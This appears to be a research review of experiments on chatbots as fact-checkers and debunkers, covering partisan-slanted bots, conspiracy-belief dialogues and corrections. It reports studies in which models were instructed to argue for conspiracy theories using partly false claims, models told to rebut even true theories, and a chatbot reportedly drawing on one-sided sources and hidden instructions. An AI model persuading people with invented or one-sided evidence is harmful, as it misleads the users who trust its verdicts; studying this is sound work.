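Lu tailored the text of a correction to the reader. A July 2026 trial with 705 American adults instead varied the source, using one chatbot with a left slant and one with a right slant. Both changed people's trust in political headlines, whether or not the chatbot shared the reader's politics. The chatbot's verdict mattered much more than its politics, and people followed the verdict even when it was wrong.

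### Two bots with different sources

Both bots used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model with web search. The researchers slanted them by giving each its own instructions and list of permitted news outlets. Each answer had to start with "true", "false" or "unverifiable" and, where possible, cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes. Participants could ask as many questions as they liked.

In study 1, participants used both bots. In study 2, they read a description of each bot with examples of its news outlets, then chose one bot to check all eight of their headlines. Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale, once without a bot and once after using one. The outcome is the difference between the two ratings.

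The headlines came from a set of 132, all less than six months old. Half were true and half were false, and half of each group favoured Democrats. To find out which party a headline favoured, the researchers had asked 356 other people how good it would be for each party if it were true, and had dropped headlines that seemed neutral.

### How the researchers measured political distance

Participants placed themselves and each bot on seven-point political scales. The distance between reader and bot is the gap between the two answers:

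Distance from bot = |reader's politics − bot's politics as the reader sees them|

The measure of distance compares a reader's own politics with the slant the reader perceives in the bot. A slightly liberal reader who considers a bot moderate is one point away from it, and a conservative who mistakes the right-leaning bot for a moderate one also counts as some distance from it. Most people recognised the intended slants.

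The researchers calculated a reader's distance from a headline the same way, using the headline's average rating from the earlier group. Those ratings were on a five-point scale, so the researchers rescaled them to seven points, which turns a 3 into a 4, the midpoint, and a 5 into a 7. A reader at 2 is five points from a headline at 7.

### Trust followed the verdict

These are the average changes in trust.

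| Headline | Bot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, wrong verdicts did about as much harm as correct verdicts did good. Wrong verdicts on false headlines did less harm, perhaps because many of those headlines seemed implausible whatever the verdict.

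A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, though not always significantly, and its effect on true headlines changed direction between the studies. In the earlier ChatGPT headline trial, an "unsure" verdict instead appeared to raise belief in false headlines. Neither trial had many inconclusive verdicts on false headlines, so the effect of such verdicts remains uncertain.

No group rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so some of the change could come from answering again. That can't explain the whole pattern, because a second rating alone would not raise trust after one verdict and lower it after another. In study 1, the gap between correct and wrong verdicts on true headlines was 1.89 points on a scale that spans four points. But the bots probably made their mistakes on harder or more obscure headlines, which may also be where people are easiest to sway.

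The study also measured trust in headlines, not belief in them. Someone might trust a headline more because a bot found a reputable outlet behind it, without becoming much surer that the event happened. As in *MisinfoEval*, participants answered soon after seeing the label, so some may have just repeated it.

### How accurate a bot needs to be

The left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones. The right-leaning bot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones. Both bots had to cite fact-checking sites, which helped them, so a bot limited to partisan news could do considerably worse.

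The results make it possible to estimate how much accuracy matters. If a bot labels a share a of true headlines correctly and calls the rest false, study 1 implies:

Average change in trust = a × 0.93 − (1 − a) × 0.96

At 85% accuracy, the average change is 0.79 − 0.14, or about +0.65. It reaches zero when accuracy is a = 0.96/(0.93 + 0.96), or about 51%. A bot that labelled true headlines by tossing a coin would leave average trust in them almost unchanged, and a less accurate one would reduce it. For false headlines, the break-even accuracy is lower, about 37%, because wrong verdicts raised trust by less than correct ones lowered it.

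This calculation leaves out "unverifiable" verdicts, and including them could change the result considerably. Suppose a cautious bot labels 60% of true headlines true, 10% false and 30% unverifiable. The average change would be +0.27 with the figures from study 1 and +0.61 with those from study 2. A developer would need to know which figure is more accurate before deciding how often a bot should label a headline unverifiable.

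### What a political match added

For false headlines, the perceived distance between reader and bot had no detectable effect on how far trust fell. For true headlines in study 1, the effect depended on the headline. The researchers' statistical model implies that each extra point of distance from the bot changed the gain in trust by:

0.099 − 0.051 × (distance from the headline)

When a headline matched the reader's own political position, a bot further from the reader was slightly more effective. When the headline was about two points from the reader's position, the bot's politics made no difference. At four points, each extra point between reader and bot reduced the gain in trust by about 0.1 points, or about 0.3 for a bot three points further away. This reduction is noticeable, but it applies only to headlines far from the reader's politics. Over all true headlines, the difference between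 matched and mismatched bots was negligible.

The loss makes sense if readers suspect a motive. A conservative may distrust a left-leaning bot that says good news for Democrats is true, because the verdict favours the bot's own side. That suspicion has no obvious basis when the same bot says a headline that helps Republicans is true.

Even for these headlines, the data don't show that a like-minded bot is best. When the researchers divided perceived distance from the bot into thirds, only the middle and furthest thirds differed significantly from each other. This supports using a bot that seems fairly moderate more than using one on the reader's side.

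The trial had no neutral bot, so it can't test this idea directly or show whether a matched bot works better than a generic one.

Study 2 adds little on this point because most people chose a bot close to their own politics, so there were few mismatched pairs to compare. It did find that the headline's politics affected how much trust fell. The researchers say trust fell less for false headlines that suited the reader, but their coefficient of +0.157 per point of distance implies that it fell less for headlines that didn't. The direction implied by the coefficient is plausible, since people already distrust bad news about their own side and have less room to lower their rating.

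### Human fact-checkers with a declared side

An earlier experiment with human-written warnings found much the same. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) showed 216 Americans six true and six false headlines. One group saw warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker" on the false headlines, another saw warnings from a "Red Fact-Checker", and a third saw none. Participants had read that the blue checker leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false, and that the red one leaned conservative and often labelled liberal politicians' statements false.

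The warnings had the same text in both colours. To make this realistic, the team used only false headlines that had been debunked both by fact-checkers on the left and by fact-checkers on the right or centre. People also rated how accurate each headline was from 1 to 7, which is closer to a measure of belief. The average ratings for the false headlines are below.

| False headline | No warning | Matched checker | Mismatched checker |
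|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the reader's politics | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Goes against the reader's politics | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |
| All | 3.31 | 2.34 | 2.31 |

Both checkers lowered belief by about a point, and neither backfired. The warnings worked best on false headlines that suited people's own politics, where their beliefs needed the most correction.

For false headlines that went against the reader's politics, only the checker with the opposite slant to the reader's lowered belief significantly. Conservatives, for example, rated false pro-liberal headlines at 1.73 with a warning from the blue checker and 2.45 with no warning. Lee and colleagues suggest that a checker that contradicts its own side seems more objective. The other evidence they cite on such "unlikely sources" is mixed. Berinsky (2015) found that unlikely sources corrected political rumours better, while Swire and colleagues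 (2017) found that a source's politics made little difference.

Each group had only about 70 people, so by the 16/d² rule the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.48 standard deviations or more between the matched and mismatched checkers. The nearly identical averages rule out a large advantage for matching, but not a small one. The experiment also lacked a neutral checker.

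### When a bot seems to favour the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) provide the main evidence that a chatbot's perceived politics matter, in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The model had to argue for the consensus among academic economists without inventing evidence.

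The groups differed only in what they read beforehand. One saw no message, and another read that AI systems in general can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A fourth read the same warning and facts linking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to that party, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

Without a warning message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which is 28% less than with no message. The share of people who completely abandoned the misconception dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning about bias had almost no effect, so people reacted specifically to the idea that the chatbot was on the other political side.

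People who read the stronger warning wrote more to the bot and argued more. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans.

The 28% figure is right only if the conversation caused the whole 1.20-point drop, but no group answered twice without a conversation. If 0.2 points of the drop would have happened anyway, the warning cut the bot's real effect by 34%. DiGiuseppe and Robison also didn't tell anyone that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so their experiment measures only the harm of appearing hostile. A publisher could avoid that harm with either a neutral bot or a matched one.

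The loss was about 0.22 standard deviations, less than half the smallest effect Lee and colleagues could reliably detect. That may be enough to explain why the two experiments seem to disagree. The tasks also differed. People checking a headline usually have little invested in it, and a link to a fact-checking site leaves them little to dispute. Someone defending their own view of the economy has more reason to look for bias in an opponent and more opportunity to argue.

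### People choose bots on their own side

The best argument for matching a chatbot's slant to the reader's politics is that people prefer it. In study 2 of the slanted-bot trial, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Among moderates, 75.4% chose the left-leaning bot.

People also choose AI systems along political lines when they have a financial reason not to. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared the output of four AI systems, then picked one to use for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 in the paid task.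 Of all participants, 71% returned to a model they had preferred earlier.

A verdict can only correct people who read it, so greater use could easily outweigh a small difference in persuasiveness. Suppose a bot raises trust in true headlines by 0.65 points among its users. If a matched version raised the share of readers who use the bot from 20% to 30%, the average gain across all readers would rise from 0.13 to about 0.20 points, even if matching made the bot no more persuasive.

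But the trial did not test whether matching increases use. Everyone in study 2 had to pick one of two slanted bots and could not choose a neutral one or decline to check. More than a third of conservatives picked the left-leaning bot. Some of the others might have been just as happy with a bot that had no declared side.

Such a bot may be hard to build, because readers see slants in ordinary models too. When researchers asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on political topics, nearly all the models seemed left-leaning, even to many Democrats. Prompting models to be more neutral reduced the perceived slant and, on average, made people more interested in using them again. A publisher could try such prompts before building a separate bot for each party.

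A matching bot can also be less accurate. By the calculation above, each percentage point of accuracy on true headlines adds about 0.019 points of trust, so a conservative who chooses a bot five points less accurate loses about 0.09 points. That loss is small, but so was the benefit of a match, which appeared only for some headlines.

Giving readers a choice also did not bring liberals and conservatives closer together. Before using a bot, the two groups trusted true headlines from reputable news agencies about equally. In study 2, after the bots had correctly confirmed these headlines, conservatives trusted them somewhat less than liberals did. The researchers suggest that the mandatory citations may partly explain such differences, since many conservatives distrust fact-checking sites.

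### Who decides what the bot reads

In the trial, academics chose the outlets, required fact-checking sources and told participants which way each bot leaned. A company that runs a bot does not have to do any of this. Since readers also followed wrong verdicts, a company that limited its bot to unreliable sources could mislead many of its users.

Some companies already restrict sources. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) reports that Trump's social network launched an AI search tool that may draw its results from a narrow set of outlets that typically support the president. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots and found that newer bots on conservative sites were dividing the market, though they performed unevenly. Most of the chatbots had changed little in response to the shift in Washington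 politics, but Grok was an exception.

Sources can also strongly influence a bot's political answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes tests in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 election races, drawing partly on conservative sources. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The testers also found that some queries contained additional instructions that users could not see. A fact-checking bot depends on searches and instructions in the same way, although checking a fact is different from recommending a candidate.

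A slant could also develop without anyone choosing it, if companies train their models on feedback from users who already lean one way. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training two copies of each model on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. The two copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model. These were questions of opinion, and the audiences were deliberately more one-sided than real ones are likely to be.

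In a smaller test with one model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, but on 3.8% when both learned from the general population. A company can therefore limit this kind of drift by pooling feedback from all its users. This would help less if Democrats and Republicans used different companies' bots. For that case, Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data and independent audits.

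## Chatbot conversations about a person's own conspiracy belief

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. This tailored the evidence to each person, whereas matching a chatbot's politics to its user changes only who seems to be giving the verdict. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% and had not recovered two months later.

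### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Participants described the theory in their own words, then explained which evidence, events or experiences had convinced them. The model condensed this into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers left out people who rated their own theory below 50, since they didn't really believe it.

The model then received the person's explanation and rating, and was instructed to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Afterwards the person rated the statement again. A control group, about 40% of participants, talked to the model for three rounds about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether dogs are better than cats.

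David Rand, one of the researchers, paraphrased a typical exchange in an interview carried by To Vima. A believer argues that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job because "jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel beams". The model replies that "a steel structure doesn't need to melt to fail", since steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit and the fires in the towers were that hot. The reply doesn't dispute the believer's fact about jet fuel but explains why it doesn't support the conclusion. One participant who had asked about the Illuminati told the model they had never before received "a response that made real, logical, sense".

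### How far belief fell, and for how long

In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief dropped by 21.4% after the conversations about conspiracies and by 1.0% after the control conversations. The difference between the groups was 16.8 points. Of the believers, 27.4% ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second experiment, with a new sample and slightly different questions, the difference was 12.3 points.

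The team surveyed the first sample again after ten days and two months. At two months, average belief was within 0.03 points of its level just after the conversation. About a third of participants did not return for that survey, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the average effect would still have been about 11 points. Copying a label can't explain a change that lasts two months, though it may explain the gains in *MisinfoEval*.

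The effect sizes, 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, are much larger than the 0.23 for a "false" label, partly because of how participants were selected. Excluding people with initial ratings below 50 limited those ratings to half the scale, which made the standard deviation small (about 15 points) and d larger. With a more typical standard deviation of 25 points, the first experiment's effect would be about 0.67. The label experiments also included many people who never believed the false post, so their belief could not fall much.

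The conversations reduced belief less among people to whom the theory mattered more. Among those who called it extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 11.4). Belief still fell by 9.1 points among people who endorsed nearly all of 15 popular conspiracy theories. The conversations also reduced belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election (by 10.6 points) and about COVID-19 (by 11.8 points). ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting reduction for antisemitic theories too.

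All of these participants were taking paid surveys, and Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, teachers have used the public version, DebunkBot, for lessons on critical thinking.

### Effects on other beliefs

In the first experiment, participants also rated their belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. The researchers removed any theory a participant had discussed with the model. Average belief in the rest fell by 3.1 points after a debunking conversation and rose by 1.6 points in the control group.

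Belief fell much more, by 9.4 points, in theories that a participant had initially rated above 50. However, it also fell by 3.3 points in the control group, who had talked about cats or firefighters. When researchers select high ratings and measure them again, some will drop by chance. Without a control group, the team would have overstated the spillover by about half. The difference between the groups was still 5.3 points after two months.

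A fall in belief in many theories at once could reflect general suspicion, or greater trust in official accounts, rather than better judgement. To check this, the survey included three conspiracies that really happened, among them MK Ultra, the CIA's secret drug experiments. Discernment between the true and false theories rose by 1.5 points more in the debunking group than in the control group, with an interval from just below zero to 3.0. This suggests better judgement but doesn't establish it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), however, reports that such dialogues build no lasting skill in telling true from false.

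In the second experiment, people said they were more willing after a debunking conversation to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but few had wanted to join one in the first place.

### The accuracy of the model's statements

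A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in sample conversations covering 11 kinds of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading, and found no political bias in any of them.

Finding no false claims among 128 is a good record, but the sample is small. The true rate of false claims could still be about 2%, which would mean one every few conversations. Most of the theories were also famous, such as those about the assassination of President Kennedy, and decades of published rebuttals give a model plenty of accurate material.

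A more serious risk is that the person may be right. In the second experiment, 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, and the model was instructed to argue against it anyway. Their belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the interval runs from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model misled them.

### Reasons compared with traits

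In these conversations, the chatbot gave different people different facts, which most personality-tailored verdicts don't do. Suppose two people think the American government planned the 9/11 attacks. One has read that jet fuel can't melt steel, and the other that a third building collapsed although no aircraft hit it. If they are the same age, vote for the same party and have similar personalities, a system that tailors to traits would give them the same text. An explanation that fire can weaken steel without melting it would answer the first person but wouldn't address the second person's main reason for the belief.

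In MIT Sloan's account of the research, Rand suggests that conspiracy theories may be hard to debunk because it's hard to assemble "just the right set of facts". A model with wide knowledge can do this in seconds, but even a well-informed person knows the evidence on only a few theories.

Tailoring to reasons also avoids guessing about the reader, because participants stated their reasons themselves. However, it requires people who are willing to write a paragraph or two about what they believe, whereas a publisher can send a trait-based verdict to someone who has never asked for one.

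A model that starts from a believer's own account can also end up writing as if that account were true. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write petitions against participants' theories to see who would sign them. Raters judged that only 49% of the petitions clearly opposed the theory, and the researchers dropped the measure. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model proposed a petition for more government transparency about aliens.

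### Which parts of the conversation mattered

The original conversations were long, polite, full of facts and apparently neutral, and any of these features might have caused the effect. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time. Their first experiment assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4.

| Version | People | Fall in belief (points) |
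|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 333 | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 127 | 11.6 |
| Shorter replies | 137 | 13.8 |
| Person knows the model will try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Rated statement leaves out the person's evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before the person gives detailed evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| No evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

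Only the version without evidence or reasoning did significantly worse than the original. An earlier draft of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported that this version had no effect, but the newer analysis finds a small one. The experiment had no control conversation. In the team's next experiment, an unrelated conversation lowered belief by 1.4 points, so persuasion without evidence may account for only two or three points of the drop.

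In the version without evidence, the model told people that the theory was false, then used stories and analogies and appealed to their feelings. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the person to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

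The other versions may still have differed from the original in their effect, because each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of six or seven points, more than half the original effect. Costello and colleagues can say that no other single feature accounts for most of the effect, but one of these features could easily contribute two or three points.

Even so, the results are relevant to tone, since the raters in Trento liked some empathy in a verdict. When the model was told to inform instead of persuade, it did far less to build rapport, but belief fell just as much. Conversations with more factual rebuttal had larger changes in belief (4.9 points per standard deviation), but conversations with more rapport did not. The rebuttal result is a correlation, because nobody assigned the amount of rebuttal within each version.

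The raters in Trento also disliked long verdicts. Asking the model to be brief cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and the number of claims from 26 to 18, with no sign of a weaker effect. But 588 words is still about ten times the length of an emotional VerMouth reply, so the experiment suggests that a publisher can shorten a long rebuttal but doesn't show that two sentences would be enough.

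### One message instead of a conversation

The team's second experiment had 903 participants and used the newer GPT-5.2. Some participants had the usual three-round conversation, some read one message from the model, and the rest talked about an unrelated topic. The single message is closer to what a publisher could offer, because a fact-check verdict is also a single text.

Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated conversation. After adjustment for initial belief and the control group, the single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). The extra rounds may help a little, perhaps because people can raise objections that the first reply didn't address.

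The single message also had a practical advantage, since only 0.8% of the people who read it left before the final rating, compared with 5.1% of those assigned to the conversation. Unpaid people would presumably abandon a long conversation even more often.

### Whether the evidence has to be personal

Every debunking arm in both experiments was tailored to the person. The model received the person's explanation of why they believed the theory, and even the single message responded to it.

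Neither of two versions shows whether a good general rebuttal of the same theory would have worked as well as a tailored one. In the first, the statement that people rated left out their evidence, but the model still knew the evidence and replied to it. In the second, the model used no evidence or reasoning. It knew the person's reasons but was told not to rebut them, so participants got neither facts nor a reply to their own reasons. The poor result of this second version shows that rebuttal is necessary.

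Costello and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest that future work vary personalisation separately. The results give some reason to expect tailoring to matter, since facts about weakened steel don't address a point about a different building. But believers in the same theory often repeat the same few arguments, and a well-written general text could cover most of them. Personalisation also added very little in the large British trial of political conversations.

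The missing test would compare three single messages of similar length: one answering the reader's own reasons, one answering another believer's reasons for the same theory, and one general rebuttal. The comparison between a message and a conversation had about 350 people per arm, enough to reliably detect a difference of 4.6 points. Detecting a gain half that size would require about 1,400 people per arm.

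### Conspiracy theories about new events

If evidence is what reduces belief, a model should be less persuasive when little evidence exists. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in the days after the attempt to shoot and kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants, each of whom believed a conspiracy theory about that event.

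The debunking conversations lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with an unrelated conversation. They also lowered belief more than a list of the known facts did. These effects are roughly half the size of those for older theories, as the evidence account predicts. But more was known about Kirk's killer than about Trump's attacker, and the effect was hardly any larger, so the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation.

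Because so little was known at the time of the Trump conversations, the model relied less on factual rebuttal than it had with older theories. It spent more of its replies urging caution and pointing people to credible sources. In one reply, it distinguished "the absence of complete transparency" from a deliberate cover-up. A verdict of "unverifiable" could also be useful if it comes with an explanation that unanswered questions are not evidence of a plot.

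The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a second gunman, this time on Trump's property. People from the earlier debunking group were less likely than the others to think the truth about this incident would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

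### A human expert or an AI

People may find it easier to accept a correction from a machine that has no visible stake in the argument. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". All of them talked to GPT-4o, which wrote in either a neutral or a human-like style.

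Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Belief fell by about 10 points among the 506 people who discussed a conspiracy theory and by about 5 points among the 449 who discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

Of the participants told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote about the model as if it were a person, 21% suspected it was an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out the suspicious participants did not change the result. A larger share of people dropped out of the "expert" group (47.5%) than of the AI group (42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind. With about 480 people per label, the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

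This finding fits with the flu-vaccine experiment, in which naming a chatbot as the source did no worse than leaving the source unspecified. The source can still matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison weakened ChatGPT's effect by telling people that it favoured the other party, but neither "AI" nor "expert" implies that kind of hostility. Across three of the conspiracy experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a reduction in belief about 2 points larger. Belief still fell by 10.7 points among people with low trust.

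### Models that argued for conspiracies

This method does not guarantee that the evidence is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

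| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

In the first two experiments, arguing against a conspiracy theory was not detectably more persuasive on average than arguing for it, but it did produce more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The promoting model tended to persuade people that a theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking model more often led them to abandon the theory.

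Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when its task was to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

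The fourth experiment also had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it, though nobody published the posts. After debunking, the share of people who would probably post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion had a much smaller effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither increase was quite statistically significant, and there was no significant change with Gemini.

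People may therefore be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they half-believe. A publisher who tracked only sharing would miss most of the damage from a false verdict, because readers could believe it without sharing it.

### Correcting a belief that a model induced

The rebuttal of the model's false claims left belief 5.8 points below its starting level in the experiment with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, and 3.2 points below in the one with standard GPT-4o. One participant in the standard GPT-4o experiment had initially rated the theory that the government spreads chemtrails "to control behavior" at 49. The rating rose to 99 after the conversation promoting the theory, then fell to 10 after GPT-4o explained, among other things, that "the trails we often see in the sky are contrails".

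In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory received the same correction, and the benefit of the debunking remained. The correction therefore did not simply make people reject whatever the model had told them.

These conditions were close to ideal for a correction. It came within minutes, everyone received it, and the correcting model had a full transcript of what the first model had said. The researchers measured belief straight afterwards, so they don't know whether some of the false belief would have returned later.

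### A confident but wrong fact-check

Readers are unlikely to notice that a verdict is wrong when it comes with specific, relevant evidence. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories slightly higher than the arguments against them (4.11 and 3.84 out of 5), although 26.5% of the promoting model's factual claims were false. When all four experiments were pooled, however, participants rated the debunking model higher.

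A mistaken verdict would probably do less harm than deliberate promotion. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it was free to invent support, but by only 4.6 when instructed to stay accurate. The effect of a model that picks the wrong label but reports its sources correctly should be nearer 4.6 points, while that of a model that repeats invented details by mistake, like the one that confirmed the false story of the murders in Jilin, could be nearer 11.9.

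Among the conversations in which standard GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. An editor therefore has to check both that each statement is true and that the evidence as a whole supports the label.

A conversational format may make errors harder to spot. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes Penn State University research in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for verifying the answers made them more sceptical.

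The mechanism study also suggests that a publisher has no reason to tell a model in advance what to conclude. Most of these debunking models had instructions to argue against whatever theory the person named, which guarantees a wrong verdict whenever the theory is true. The version that informed people about the evidence and said which claims were true or false lowered belief just as much.

Some wrong verdicts will still reach readers, and a later correction helps only those who see it. Suppose a wrong verdict raises belief by 11.9 points, and a correction leaves the people it reaches 3.2 points below where they started. If the correction reaches 30% of the original readers, their average belief is about 7.4 points higher than before the fact-check. The correction would have to reach nearly 80% of them to bring the average back to its starting level.

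## Personal answers compared with a standard text

In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot always replied to the person's own reasons, so Costello and colleagues couldn't tell how well a good general rebuttal would have worked. Other teams have compared a personal answer with a standard text, but most delivered the personal answer in a conversation, which makes the results harder to interpret. Someone talking to a chatbot may spend longer on the subject, read more evidence and raise objections. Any of these could weaken a false belief, even if the chatbot gave everybody the same facts.

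### A fact sheet for vaccine sceptics

*Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* reports a study in which 743 people who were sceptical about vaccines either read a myth-busting fact sheet or had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation lowered confidence in sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and intentions to refuse a COVID vaccine by 4.3%. The fact sheet lowered each by less than 1.9%.

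However, both lowered agreement with misinformation about COVID vaccines by more than 6%, so the fact sheet was at least somewhat persuasive. It may have missed the doubts that mattered most to its readers. For example, a paragraph explaining that vaccines don't alter DNA doesn't help someone who caught COVID twice after being vaccinated and concluded that the vaccine doesn't work. ChatGPT can address that conclusion as soon as the person mentions it. If such omissions explain the gap, a longer fact sheet with a good index might provide some of the same benefit.

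ChatGPT had the most effect on people who were concerned about whether vaccines work, and little effect on people who mistrusted institutions. That makes sense, because trial results can answer doubts about effectiveness, but those results come from the institutions that the second group mistrusts. Neither the conversation nor the fact sheet significantly changed broader scepticism about vaccines.

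A month later, the effect on intentions to refuse a COVID vaccine was smaller. The experiment had no group that went without a correction, but that doesn't affect the gap between the conversation and the fact sheet.

### A textbook explanation for psychology myths

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* reports a preregistered experiment with 375 people who strongly believed a misconception about psychology. A well-known misconception is that people learn better when teaching suits their "learning style". One group discussed their own misconception with a chatbot, another read a textbook-style refutation, and a third had a neutral conversation with a chatbot.

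The personalised conversation reduced belief in the misconception more than the textbook text did, both immediately and ten days later. By two months, the two had about the same effect, and both groups still believed it less than the neutral group did. The textbook text might therefore work as well for a teacher who wants a lasting correction.

But with only about 125 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a lasting advantage for the chatbot of 0.2 standard deviations.

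Both conversations made people feel more engaged and more confident than the textbook did, even though the neutral one corrected nothing. Those feelings are therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has corrected a belief.

### Equal time with an official text

Trials on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers, show how much the time spent can matter. In an earlier American trial, talking to GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intention to vaccinate by about 4 points more than a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did. But parents talked to the chatbot for twelve minutes on average and had to spend only one minute on the brochure.

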